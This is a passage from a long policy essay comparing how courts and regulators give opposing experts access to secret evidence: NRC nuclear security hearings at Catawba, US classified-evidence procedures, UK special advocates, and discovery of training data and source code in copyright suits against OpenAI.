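| Time to file contentions after getting access | 25 days, or until the general deadline if that is later | The same |

An opponent in a nuclear case has 25 days to file a specific objection based on a security document, but can ask for more documents if the judges admit the objection. By comparison, Michael Barr's team spent about 18 months with Toyota's code.

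The deadlines may become tighter. The NRC rescinded a few hearing rules in *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025), before the Belews Creek notice came out. In March 2026 it proposed larger changes in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*. The law firm Pillsbury says the proposal would not materially change the tests for standing or for admissible contentions, but would significantly change the time allowed for filing contentions. According to Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), complexity and competing obligations would no longer justify an extension. A small group whose only expert has another job would probably need extra time for those reasons.

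### Plutonium fuel at Catawba

The fullest public record of these rules in use comes from a dispute over four assemblies of mixed oxide (MOX) fuel made with plutonium from surplus nuclear weapons. In February 2003 Duke asked the NRC for permission to test them in one of Catawba's two reactors, where they would be among the 193 assemblies in the core. The test was part of a US-Russian programme to dispose of such plutonium.

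Between the fuel's delivery and its loading into the reactor, Duke would have enough plutonium on site to fall under Category I, the NRC's strictest security category. Only two other US facilities, both fuel plants, were in that category. Duke asked for exemptions from some of its rules on worker clearances, searches, barriers and the armed response team.

The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League (BREDL), a regional environmental group, opposed the plan. Its lawyer was Diane Curran, and its expert was Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists. Both had higher security clearances than SGI requires. After Curran and Lyman signed non-disclosure affidavits, Duke itself asked for a protective order, and the judges issued one on December 15, 2003. The two then read Duke's submission on how it would protect the fuel.

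BREDL also asked to see the orders that the NRC had issued after the attacks of September 11, 2001, requiring every US nuclear power plant to strengthen its security. The details were secret and included the "design basis threat", which is the attack that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. Curran argued that nobody could judge an exemption without knowing the standard it departed from, and that without the orders BREDL would have to base its objections on a "sheer guess". The NRC staff replied that they would not use the secret orders either and would judge Duke's plan only against the published regulations.

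On January 29, 2004, the judges ordered the staff to show BREDL four of these security orders and the related guidance, including the revised threat and new rules on guards' training and fatigue. A few days later the judges ruled that Curran and Lyman could attend a closed meeting between Duke and the staff, and the staff cancelled the meeting. On February 18 the commissioners reversed both decisions.

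### Why the commissioners said no

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2004) based its decision entirely on need to know, which it called "a much narrower standard than general relevance". Nobody doubted that Curran and Lyman were trustworthy. A document had to be indispensable, so wanting it for context was not enough, and BREDL could assume that Catawba would obey every general security order. The case concerned only the extra protection that the plutonium required, which Duke had described in the submission that Lyman had already read.

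In a lawsuit like Jean Bookout's, each side can normally get a document if it is relevant. Under the commissioners' test, most relevant documents would stay secret, even from an expert everyone trusts.

The commissioners usually wait until a case is over before reviewing the judges' rulings. They stepped in early because no later decision could undo a disclosure: "A bell cannot be unrung." They also reasoned that the chance of an accidental breach grows in proportion to the number of people who have the information, even if all of them have clearances and do their best. (How often shared secrets actually leak is a separate question.)

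The commissioners then told judges how to handle future requests. The staff should make the first decision on need to know, and judges should give that decision "considerable deference". If judges overrule the staff, they should release as little as possible, perhaps only part of a document or a redacted version. On the cancelled meeting, the commissioners held that judges have no power over how the staff carry out their reviews.

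The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League (BREDL) responded with a press release, *Post-9/11 Terrorism Measures Not Applicable to Duke's Plutonium Fuel* (2004), under the line "NRC Chooses Secrecy Over Security".

BREDL filed its security contentions in March without the secret orders, and the judges admitted one of the contentions in April. This gave the commissioners some support, because the missing documents had not kept BREDL out of the hearing. But their absence may have affected which objections BREDL could make. The commissioners ruled another contention inadmissible, which would have required Duke to meet the stricter standards that the NRC had imposed on the two fuel plants after 2001. They made that ruling in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2004) of July 7, and also declined to reconsider their February decision.

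### What Lyman could see after February

Once a contention was admitted, BREDL could ask for documents to prove it, but every request started a new argument about need to know. In June 2004 the staff refused to provide a set of documents, saying that Lyman was not a security expert, although they had not objected when he read Duke's submission six months earlier.

The judges let all sides question the expert. In the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2004) of July 2, they acknowledged that he might have little practical experience of guard tactics, but he had spent years studying the security of nuclear materials and had briefed US intelligence bodies on nuclear terrorism. They found that he knew enough to ask "appropriate probing questions". The commissioners later upheld the finding, according to an October ruling by the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board (2004).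 The definition of need to know in force in 2004 did not mention expertise, but it did by 2010, so a challenger now has to prove its expert's competence at the start.

In August the dispute was with Duke, which had refused to show BREDL two parts of Catawba's security plan. The judges overruled the company in the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2004) of August 13. In an autumn ruling published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the judges agreed with the staff that BREDL needed the version of the plan that would be in force while the fuel was on site, partly because Duke was relying on its existing guards to protect the plutonium.

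That reason is hard to reconcile with the February decision, in which the commissioners had treated the plant's ordinary security as something BREDL could take for granted. They could answer that BREDL's needs had changed, because by autumn it had to prove an objection rather than just state one. The commissioners had already said that need to know can differ between stages of a case. Still, an expert who can see the ordinary security only at the later stage may never learn of a weakness in it that would have made a better objection.

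In October the commissioners reversed another ruling in BREDL's favour, which would have given it two classified guidance documents for Category I facilities. They reasoned that the guidance dealt with large fuel plants, while Catawba was a power station that would have four plutonium assemblies for a short time, each more than 12 feet long and weighing about 1,500 pounds. They saw "no rational reason" for Catawba's security to differ significantly from what it already had.

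BREDL protested that this came close to deciding the case before the hearing. The commissioners disagreed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2004) of December 8. They pointed to a footnote that had left the judges to decide whether Duke's measures were adequate, and said they would review the outcome with an open mind. But they accepted that a ruling on need to know sometimes has to touch on the merits. To decide whether a document is indispensable, they have to form a view of what matters in the case before the expert has presented her evidence.

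On December 17, less than a month before the hearing, the judges gave BREDL part of one more document, a staff paper on insider threats. The commissioners had approved some of the paper's proposals and rejected others. BREDL could see the approved sections, which had become official policy.

### Where the papers could be kept

Once an expert has access, it matters a great deal where she may work and whether she can keep notes. In a 1977 case about the Diablo Canyon plant in California, an NRC appeal board suggested that judges might let opponents read a security plan only at the applicant's offices or the hearing site, and might ban copies and notes. Readers might then have to return to refresh their memories, but the board thought the extra security could justify a longer hearing. In 1983, the terms for the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina allowed experts to take notes but kept those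 notes at the applicant's site. Under those terms, an expert has to write her report there or from memory, and trust the applicant not to read her notes.

At Catawba, Curran kept some SGI in a steel cabinet at her law firm, but she had to read other documents at the NRC or at Duke's law firm. Shortly before the hearing, she asked to keep the exhibits in her office. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Duke Energy Corporation* (2004), a conference call transcript, records the argument that followed.

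An NRC inspector had found that Curran was protecting her existing documents properly. The NRC's staff still objected, because the exhibits could include the guards' response procedures and maps of Catawba's cameras. Judge Anthony Baratta asked whether the rules required the same storage for both sets of documents, and the staff's lawyer said yes. Duke's law firm, a few blocks away, already had the more sensitive documents in its office. Baratta then asked whether material is most at risk in storage, in use or in transit, and neither the lawyer nor his colleagues knew.

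Duke's lawyer argued that every additional location weakens security. He reported that a package from Curran's firm had arrived that week without the required marking on its inner envelope, though nobody outside had seen the contents. At an earlier session, recorded in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Duke Energy Corporation Catawba Nuclear Station, Units 1 & 2* (2004), Judge Ann Marshall Young had remarked that everyone seemed to have slipped up at some point, though never in a major way. Curran had asked at that session for a single document listing all the handling rules, because the protective order did not mention the envelope marking.

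The judges let Curran keep the exhibits at her office if an independent NRC inspector approved her storage. They thought carrying secret papers back and forth between offices made a loss more likely.

### Four conditions, and their reversal

The hearing on BREDL's security contention took place from January 11 to 14, 2005. Neither the public nor a BREDL representative named Zeller could attend, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fight over Duke Energy Fuel Test Pits Security, Disclosure*. Steve Nesbit, who managed the project for Duke, told the reporter that opponents who "have no case" complain about the process.

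One dispute was over the wording of an NRC regulation, which requires a site with this much plutonium to be able to stop thieves who can operate "as two or more teams". Duke and the staff thought a plan for two teams was enough, while BREDL wanted Duke to prepare for at least three. The judges held that Duke had to be ready for two teams and for more than two, and were not satisfied that it had shown it was.

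On March 3 the staff issued the licence change and the exemptions. The judges had not yet ruled. Their decision came a week later, and in April they published a redacted version, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Final Partial Initial Decision* (2005). They approved Duke's exemptions on four conditions:

- Duke had to tighten a security procedure that applied to everyone, including guards. The details are blacked out.
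- Before the fuel arrived, Duke had to show in tabletop exercises and mock attacks that it could stop a theft.
- Duke had to monitor part of the site continuously until the fuel was in the reactor.
- It had to finish its written procedures for receiving and storing the fuel, including how it would work with the local police.

Duke complied, and nobody appealed. The commissioners then reviewed the case on their own initiative, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2005), issued on June 20, rejected all four conditions. The commissioners found that the judges had overestimated how attractive the fuel would be to terrorists. In their view, Duke and the staff had shown that the guards could defeat both attacks BREDL had described, so the exemptions were safe without further conditions. They also told judges to refer future questions about the design basis threat to the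 Commission.

BREDL formally lost, since Duke got its exemptions and the conditions were removed. But Duke had already carried out measures that three judges thought necessary after hearing Lyman's evidence. Outsiders cannot tell whether those measures fixed a real weakness, because the relevant passages are secret. The commissioners disagreed with the judges, though both had the full record. The transcripts mention handling mistakes by several parties but no case of SGI reaching an outsider.

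### Is "indispensable" a fair test?

An expert has to show that a document is indispensable before she can read it. Lyman could argue only from the public versions of the security orders and from what he knew about nuclear security. The judges can read the document themselves, but they don't know what the expert would look for in it. A rule about guards' working hours might seem irrelevant to a judge but matter to someone working out when an attack would succeed.

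At Catawba, the staff supported Duke's exemptions in the hearing while also deciding which of their own documents BREDL could use against them. Even if all their refusals were sincere, a party that expects to win has little reason to think its opponent needs more evidence. Yet the commissioners had told the judges to defer to the staff. The staff know what the documents contain and what an attacker could do with them. That is a good reason to hear from them first, but a weaker reason to defer to them, at least when the dispute is about whether a document would help the other side's case. A separate office could make the first decision about access, much as the judges used an independent inspector for Curran's storage.

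The commissioners' best argument is that judges can later release a document they wrongly withheld, but they can't undo showing one to an expert. The secret orders also applied to every operating nuclear plant, so a leak could have endangered far more people than the four assemblies did.

But a refusal can also become permanent. The plutonium needed special protection only until Duke loaded it into the reactor, so a later ruling in Lyman's favour would have come too late to improve that protection. The argument that risk grows in proportion to the number of people with access is also weak in this case. People at every US nuclear power plant already had the orders, so two more readers with high clearances would have added very little risk.

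A strict test of need may well be right for an AI developer's most dangerous test results. The virologist could meet it for a particular set of model answers if she could name the claim she would use them to check. She would find it harder to meet for logs, because she may be looking for a problem that nobody has described yet.

Some challengers don't get a closed hearing. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a citizens' group, opposed a storage site for used fuel at Diablo Canyon. In 2006 it persuaded the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit that the NRC had to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack there. The NRC then did so and found no significant impact, relying partly on secret information. The group asked for a closed hearing where it could examine that information, and the NRC refused. In 2011 the same court ruled that the group was not entitled to one, so its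 experts never got to check the secret information.

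## How do cleared lawyers and reviewers test classified evidence?

Governments sometimes rely in court on classified information, which officials have decided must stay secret to protect national security. The opponent may be a terrorism suspect who has no chance of getting a security clearance, an official finding that a person can be trusted with secrets. Courts can instead let someone with a clearance test the evidence on the suspect's behalf.

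In the United States, the lawyer cleared to read classified evidence is usually the client's own. Britain appoints a second lawyer, called a special advocate, who can barely speak to the client after reading the evidence. Outside court, an intelligence agency can bring in analysts to argue with its own staff, as the CIA did in 1976 with a panel known as Team B.

| | US cleared lawyer or expert | UK special advocate | Team B analyst |
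|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The client, or a court that appoints a lawyer for him | The Attorney General, who is a government minister | The CIA |
| What they may see | What the government discloses or a judge orders, sometimes only a summary | In principle, all the relevant secret material | The same intelligence as the CIA's own analysts |
| Whom they may talk to | The client, but not about the secrets | The client, until the secrets arrive; after that, only with permission | Each other and the agency, since they have no client |

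### Secret evidence in a US criminal trial

A defendant who knows secrets can threaten to reveal them at trial in the hope that prosecutors will drop the case. Lawyers call this graymail. The U.S. Congress passed the *Classified Information Procedures Act* (1980) to prevent graymail without depriving defendants of evidence that helps them.

Suppose a contractor charged over an illegal trip abroad says that an intelligence agency approved it, and a classified cable may prove him right. The court appoints a security officer from the Justice Department, who helps the defence lawyers apply for clearances. Lawyers generally need a clearance to participate fully in the case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024), and courts have appointed cleared lawyers when the original lawyers had no clearance. Judges and jurors are exempt,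 and defendants usually are too. But some courts have made defendants apply, and those who failed to get a clearance could not see the classified information or hear about it from their own lawyers.

Before handing over the cable, the government can ask the judge to let it delete parts of the text, or give the defence a summary or a written admission of the facts instead. The judge may decide this without hearing from the defence, and then has to guess how the contractor's lawyers would have used the full text.

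If defence lawyers expect to use classified information at trial, they must specifically describe it in a written notice beforehand. The judge can exclude anything they leave out. Prosecutors therefore learn about the defence's plans early. In return, if the judge allows the information, the government normally has to give the defence any evidence it will use to rebut that information.

The government can then ask for a hearing on whether the cable is relevant and admissible. The judge must close the hearing if the Attorney General certifies that an open one might reveal secrets, and must explain the ruling on each item in writing. If the judge rules for the contractor, the government can again offer a summary or an admission. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the contractor "substantially the same ability to make his defense". An admission that the agency approved the trip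 would probably be enough, but a summary might not be if the case depended on the cable's exact wording.

If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still block disclosure by filing a sworn objection. The contractor then cannot use the cable, but the judge must dismiss the charges unless dismissal would not serve the interests of justice. If it would not, the judge can instead dismiss only some of the charges, decide the disputed point against the government or strike a witness's testimony. The government can appeal immediately, even during the trial, while the contractor has to wait until after a conviction.

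The government can always keep its secret, but it may lose the case as a result. A tribunal could give an AI developer a similar choice. If the developer wanted to rely on a secret biology test, it would have to show the test to the virologist, give her a substitute that served her equally well, or stop citing it. This would put little pressure on a developer that had already released its model and wanted nothing from the tribunal.

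The Act does not apply to civil cases. In those cases, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, and if the court upholds it, the court excludes the evidence no matter how much the other side needs it.

### The secure room for Guantanamo lawyers

People held at the US naval base in Guantanamo Bay can ask the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to decide whether their detention is lawful. Its judges have written their own rules for secret evidence in these cases. The court's *Second Amended Protective Order for Habeas Cases Involving Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2025) covers some of the government's most sensitive material in two cases brought by one detainee, Nashwan al-Tamir.

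Each of his lawyers needs a clearance at that level and must sign an agreement to obey the order. The same rules apply to interpreters, investigators and anyone else hired to help, presumably including a technical expert. The government provides and pays for a secure area where they can read the documents, take notes and write on approved computers. Anything they write that might contain secrets stays there until a security officer confirms that it contains none. The officer comes from the Justice Department, which is also defending the case, but the officer may not reveal what the lawyers say or read except to report a violation or carry out the order.

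The order presumes that a lawyer needs to know everything the government has about her client. At Catawba, by contrast, Edwin Lyman had to show that each document was indispensable. The government can overcome the presumption for highly sensitive material by taking it to the judge privately, and it normally has to tell the lawyer the same day. The order doesn't require the government to disclose classified information, so even a lawyer who is presumed to be a proper person to receive a document may still have to fight to get it.

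A cleared lawyer can keep meeting her client after she reads the classified evidence, but she can't tell him anything classified that he didn't tell her first. To share more, she must ask a "privilege team" of government lawyers and intelligence or law-enforcement staff who have no other part in his case. The team passes her request to the agency that can declassify the information. If an informer had said the client was at a training camp in a particular year, she could ask the client in general terms where he was that year, but a more specific question might reveal who the informer is.

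The lawyer also needs permission to discuss the material with lawyers for other detainees, even if the same informer appears in their cases. Officials must not refuse unreasonably, and she can go to the judge if they do. If a newspaper publishes one of the secrets, she may discuss the article but not confirm that it is right. If she breaks these rules, she can lose her clearance and be prosecuted.

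### Airport security secrets in civil cases

Congress has made an exception in civil lawsuits for sensitive security information (SSI), which is unclassified but legally protected detail about transport security, such as screening procedures and the names on the no-fly list. Section 525(d) of a 2006 spending law, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 5441, Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2007* (2006), gives people suing in federal district courts a conditional right to see SSI.

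The party must have a substantial need for the information and be unable to get an equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. The lawmakers who negotiated the text expected a month's delay to count as hardship. Anyone who will read the material goes through the same criminal-record and terrorism checks as an airport worker, and the judge issues a protective order. The government can still prevent access by showing that access would put the nation at risk, and the negotiators expected the government to describe a specific risk to the transport system. If the judge grants access, the government can appeal immediately. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $50,000.

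This is much closer to what a challenger would want than the nuclear rules, because a judge decides whether access is needed and the government has to prove the danger. But litigants were slow to benefit. Ten years after Congress passed the section, the privacy group EPIC (2016) told an appeals court that two district courts had granted lawyers access under it.

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian academic who had been on the no-fly list, brought one of those cases. At her trial in 2013, Judge William Alsup had to clear the courtroom before a witness discussed SSI. According to the civil-liberties website Papers, Please!, a spectator said he had a "secret" clearance and asked to stay. Alsup told him to leave. Jeffrey Kahn, a law professor advising Ibrahim's lawyers, could stay because the government had approved him to receive SSI for this trial. The spectator's clearance showed that he was trustworthy,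 but he didn't need this information. Alsup later found that an FBI agent had put Ibrahim on the list by filling in a form incorrectly, an error she could hardly have proved without access to government records.

In a more recent case, *Khairullah v. McHenry*, Judge Mastroianni (2025) applied the section to secret evidence that the government itself wanted to use. Fifteen Muslim Americans had sued over the federal terrorism watchlist. In April 2024 the government gave the judge secret papers arguing that the court had no power to hear at least one plaintiff's claims, and asked him to rule without showing the papers to the other side. He accepted that watchlist status was SSI but refused the request, holding that the government could not use secret evidence to end or reshape a case without letting anyone contest it. The plaintiffs' lawyers could read the papers on an attorneys'-eyes-only basis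 once they had passed the checks.

The government asked the judge to reconsider and release only one section of its argument. He thought that would withhold too much, but let the government black out each plaintiff's watchlist status, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Khairullah v. Garland*. The protective order followed in June 2025, more than a year after the government filed the papers.

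### Britain's special advocates

Until 2013, a British government department that was sued for damages could not show secret evidence to the judge while hiding it from the claimant. It could ask the court to exclude the evidence, but then neither side could use it. Ministers complained that they had to settle claims they might have won. Parliament responded with the Justice and Security Act 2013, which lets civil courts hold closed hearings without the claimant or his lawyers. A special advocate, a barrister with high-level security clearance, represents the claimant's interests at these hearings.

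The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley's review of the Act, describes how this works. The advocate can talk freely to the claimant and his ordinary lawyers until the government serves the secret material on her. After that, she needs the court's permission to send them anything beyond an acknowledgement, and the government sees the proposed message and can object. The claimant can still write to her. When a case has two special advocates, one sometimes delays reading the material so that she can keep talking to the claimant, but the two advocates can't discuss it during that time.

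The advocate's first job is to get more of the material released. She lists the passages she thinks the claimant could safely see. The two sides agree on many of these, and the judge rules on the rest. Often they settle on a gist, a summary that leaves out the damaging details. If the judge refuses to let the government withhold something, the government can still keep it secret, but the judge can then stop the government from relying on it or order the government to concede a point. The government told Ouseley that it had never withheld material after a judge refused permission.

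At the closed trial, the special advocate can cross-examine witnesses and argue that the evidence is weak. She may also call her own evidence, but special advocates describe this power as largely illusory and have used it in only one set of cases. Opposing experts therefore play almost no role in the British system.

### When the client must get a gist

Suppose a secret report says that a man met a bomb-maker in Leeds on March 3. His special advocate can point out that the report is second-hand, that the informer has lied before, or that another document contradicts it. But she cannot know that the man was at his sister's wedding in Glasgow that day, because he doesn't know that the date matters and so has no reason to tell her.

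In *AF (No 3)* in 2009, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that terrorism suspects under control orders must receive enough information about the allegations to give effective instructions to their representatives. These orders imposed restrictions such as curfews on suspects who had not been convicted. The government gives an ordinary gist only if it does no harm to national security. But under *AF (No 3)*, the government may have to either reveal something damaging or drop that part of its case, and it may lose if it drops it.

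The rule protects people whose freedom the state has severely restricted. Courts have usually held that it does not apply when someone sues the government under the 2013 Act. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the Supreme Court also declined to apply it to an employee challenging a vetting decision. Someone challenging an AI company's safety claims would be in a position closer to Tariq's than to that of a man under curfew.

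The gap would also matter less to the virologist, because a public-health group has no private knowledge of how a developer tested its model, whereas the man in Leeds knows where he was. But the group may have other specialists who would recognise a mistake she had missed, and she would need to describe the problem to them in some form.

### The advocates' complaints and the government's answer

UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) reports that thirty-three special advocates sent a joint submission to the Ouseley review. They had waited years for a searchable database of closed judgments that ministers had promised before the Act passed, and they were short of support staff and training. They said government lawyers tended to withhold whole documents, leaving the advocates to argue for the release of each passage, and answers to urgent requests often came after the deadline.

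The government replied that advocates were increasingly using requests to contact claimants to try to get closed material disclosed, and that checking these requests took a lot of work. It also defended the system as a whole, saying it could now fight cases it would previously have had to settle.

Ouseley mostly agreed with the government about the system and with the advocates about their working conditions. He found that almost none of the cases with closed hearings could have gone ahead without them. The closed material sometimes helped the challenger. The Campaign Against Arms Trade won its appeal over British arms exports to Saudi Arabia, and Ouseley thought it would have lost without the secret evidence. But he called the lack of resources for advocates a significant defect. He visited a library of closed judgments at the Royal Courts of Justice in London and found that no judge, special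 advocate or government lawyer had ever used it. He was not convinced that this had put the advocates at a disadvantage, since the government's lawyers had no searchable database either.

Ouseley was more worried about settlements. The government had not defended any of the damages claims he reviewed all the way to trial. The claims tended to settle after the special advocate and the government had learned what the government might have to disclose, but before it disclosed anything. The government routinely kept special advocates out of the negotiations, so the claimant's ordinary lawyers had to bargain without anyone on their side who knew how strong the secret evidence was. Ouseley recommended letting special advocates attend and give their view privately to the government's team.

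The government did not reply to Ouseley's review until May 2024. A month earlier, 25 practising special advocates had told the Attorney General that they would take no new appointments (Rogerson, 2024). The government rejected 4 of Ouseley's 20 recommendations, including the one on negotiations (UK Human Rights Blog, 2024). The Law Society Gazette quotes the government's view that the advocates' presence was neither necessary nor appropriate for national security. In *Washed-up* (2024), Angus McCullough, a senior special advocate, wrote that he would not return until the government carried out the recommendations. The Attorney General has still found new recruits, including Emilie Pottle, whose appointment Temple Garden Chambers announced in April 2025 (*Emilie Pottle appointed as a Special Advocate by the Attorney-General*, 2025).

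Many people seem to prefer even a weak advocate to none. The Omagh Bombing Inquiry's *Ruling on the Applications for the Appointment of Special Advocates* records that most of the survivors and bereaved families in the public inquiry into the 1998 bombing asked for special advocates, because the inquiry could exclude them and their lawyers from closed hearings.

### Why not clear the claimant's own lawyer?

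Britain could do what the United States does and let the claimant's chosen lawyer read the secret evidence. British lawyers call this a confidentiality ring. Judges have considered it for national-security material in cases under the 2013 Act but have not used it, for reasons Ouseley thought compelling. The client still couldn't give instructions about evidence he hadn't seen, and his lawyer would have to hide things from him. The lawyer might reveal something by accident, even by falling silent at the wrong moment, or come under pressure to talk. Lawyers who failed the vetting would be embarrassed, and those who passed might have trouble taking later cases because of what they knew.

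All of this also applies to the lawyers for Guantanamo detainees, and US judges have accepted the risk. The American arrangement is much better for testing evidence because the person who reads the secrets already knows the client's story and can keep asking the client about it, though the British one better protects against accidental disclosure. For technical evidence, the American model looks better, since an expert often learns what to ask only after seeing the data.

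### Team B

Some of President Ford's intelligence advisers thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, and in 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let panels of outsiders examine the evidence. These outsiders, known as Team B, did not represent clients as lawyers do. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic aims. The organisers deliberately picked members who took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the agency did. The panel received the same secret intelligence as the CIA analysts writing that year's official estimate, and the two groups then debated their conclusions.

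The panel had wide access and every reason to look for faults, but its members served by invitation and could not publish their report, which stayed classified until 1992. The Boston Globe nevertheless reported on the exercise in October 1976, and the New York Times described the panel's conclusions on December 26. The source could have been a panel member or one of the officials who had been briefed.

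### Who controls the clearance?

In all of these arrangements, the government decides who is trustworthy, even when it is also the opponent. A Justice Department officer determines whether a Guantanamo lawyer has the necessary clearance. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks the fingerprints and names of people suing over its secrets.

After British special advocates get their clearances, the government may run a "taint check" on those who have worked on earlier closed cases, to see whether they already know something they could let slip to the new claimant. This can take weeks. The advocates told Ouseley that the results seemed inconsistent, that they got no reasons, and that they knew of no refusal that had been reversed. He thought the checks reasonable in principle but recommended published guidance, brief reasons and a quick review. The most experienced advocates are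 the most likely to fail, and an AI evaluator who had worked with several developers could have the same problem.

A court can still keep control of the other terms. In 2012 the US government tried to replace the court's protective order for six Guantanamo detainees with its own memorandum. Judge Royce Lamberth rejected this in *In re Guantanamo Bay Detainee Continued Access to Counsel* (2012). He wrote that a prisoner seeking the court's help should not first have to "beg leave of the Executive's grace" (quoted in emptywheel's *Judge Lamberth Upholds Gitmo Detainees’ Right to Counsel*, 2012).

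## What have AI lawsuits opened to opposing experts?

The copyright cases against OpenAI show what a court can make an AI developer reveal to its opponents. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, saying they had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. Other newspapers and several groups of book authors brought similar cases, and a federal court in Manhattan now handles many of them together. OpenAI argues that training a model on published text is fair use, which US copyright law allows without permission. The court had not decided that question as of November 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

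The two sides have spent years arguing about evidence. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rules on most of these disputes, and District Judge Sidney Stein can overrule her.

### Training data and source code

In 2024 lawyers for a group of authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, agreed with OpenAI on terms for inspecting the text it had used to train its models. Futurism calls this the first time OpenAI had let an outside party view that data. The lawyers had to visit a secure room at the company's San Francisco headquarters and use a computer not connected to the internet or any shared network. Visitors had to show identification, sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement, and leave their electronic devices outside. They could take notes but not make copies. A rival could learn a lot from seeing which texts OpenAI had chosen, though Futurism mocked the ban on copying because the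 public had written the material.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) describes in more detail how such a room works. It covers Microsoft's data used in the later stages of training OpenAI's models. Experts give five days' notice, and Microsoft must try to let their automated searches run day and night. They type notes on a separate computer and, at the end of each day, copy them onto a portable device under supervision. The notes may include statistics, such as the number of matches for a search, but none of the data itself. Microsoft may watch from outside the room, and it must also provide a nearby room with internet access where it does not monitor the experts. If the experts want an extract for a report, Microsoft has seven business days to supply it or object.

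The newspapers had trouble with the amount of data. OpenAI had several hundred terabytes of unstructured text, so it set up a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on larger hardware) for their searches. In a joint letter to Wang on November 1, 2024, The New York Times and Daily News disagreed with OpenAI about almost everything that had happened since. The newspapers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said OpenAI had refused or delayed software they needed. They had spent 27 person-days on the inspection and found millions of their works, but didn't know how many more there were. OpenAI said the newspapers' consultants had caused the disruptions by overwhelming the system with badly formed searches. It also said they had made hundreds of irrelevant software requests, some for programs that did not exist.

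The newspapers wanted OpenAI to do the searching itself and state which of their works it had used for each model. OpenAI replied that it could not easily identify those works. The newspapers had listed nearly 20 million works and, by OpenAI's count, asked almost 500 million questions about them.

In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the newspapers relied on recent sworn testimony from an OpenAI employee. If the newspapers are right, their experts spent weeks doing by hand what OpenAI could have done for them. An opposing expert may need to ask early what search tools the company's staff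 use.

### The lost searches

According to the newspapers' account, quoted by Austin (2024), OpenAI's engineers erased the search data on one of the machines on November 14, 2024. The newspapers said they and their experts had already spent over 150 hours searching since the start of that month. OpenAI recovered most of the data, but without the file names and folder structure. The newspapers said they could not tell from the recovered files where OpenAI had used their articles, so they had to start again. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the data on purpose, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*.

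OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* gives a different account. OpenAI says the Times requested a change to the machine's setup that wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, which the Times was wrongly using to store its searches. According to OpenAI, no actual data was lost and the Times only had to run the searches again.

On either account, the experts had stored their results on a machine that their opponent controlled. In the Toyota cases, a neutral administrator ran the computers. That arrangement would have spared the two sides an argument about who was to blame, though it would not have prevented every mistake. Experts also need a backup that the evidence holder cannot read or change.

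### Orders for whole datasets

Judges have sometimes required companies to hand over data rather than just show it. In January 2025, a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to give authors' lawyers a complete dataset used to train GPT-4, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). OpenAI had offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more, and the authors argued this would miss some of the copying. The judge let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical details secret and told both sides to file a security plan under seal.

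In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge gave authors access to more of the datasets Meta used to fine-tune its models, but refused them the raw data because there was too much of it to produce. Debevoise also notes that the court in the Times case allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code, but only in a secure room with no internet.

### Which experts could look

The authors' cases in New York have a three-level protective order much like the Californian template. The *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), which Wang signed that March, lets each side show source code to its outside lawyers and up to three outside experts. Michael Barr's team in the Toyota cases was larger, with seven engineers.

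Unusually, the order lets lawyers investigate their own expert and sign a declaration that she has no disqualifying ties, without having to name her. She must never have worked for the company that owns the material. She must also never have worked or consulted for one of its direct competitors, and must not expect to. The order defines a direct competitor as any company that develops AI models, tools or services to sell or offer to the public, so having advised a small AI start-up for a week would disqualify her.

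A specialist with such ties can still get access, but her side must identify her and explain the problem. The company then has 10 days to file a motion to block her access. This is better for a challenger than the Californian template, under which the expert's side must go to the judge if the company objects. But many of the specialists best able to examine a model would have to give up their anonymity.

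The attorneys'-eyes-only label caused a separate dispute, because the newspapers wanted to show some of OpenAI's documents to their executives. By July 2025, OpenAI had produced 26,971 documents and marked about half of them attorneys' eyes only, according to Wang (2025), in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc*. OpenAI proposed that the newspapers review the roughly 13,500 marked documents again and pick at most 500 to show their executives, and OpenAI could still object to each one. Wang thought it improbable that OpenAI had labelled so many documents without also sorting them by subject, and she told the two sides to keep negotiating.

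### The price of questioning the model

The Times also wanted its expert to query OpenAI's models. According to HackSignal's *OpenAI's $15,000 Model Inspection Cap Sparks Legal Battle with New York Times*, OpenAI proposed a secure, isolated environment and a $15,000 allowance for queries, after which the Times would pay half the retail price. The Times estimated that it needed about $800,000 of queries at retail prices, so its share would have been about $392,500.

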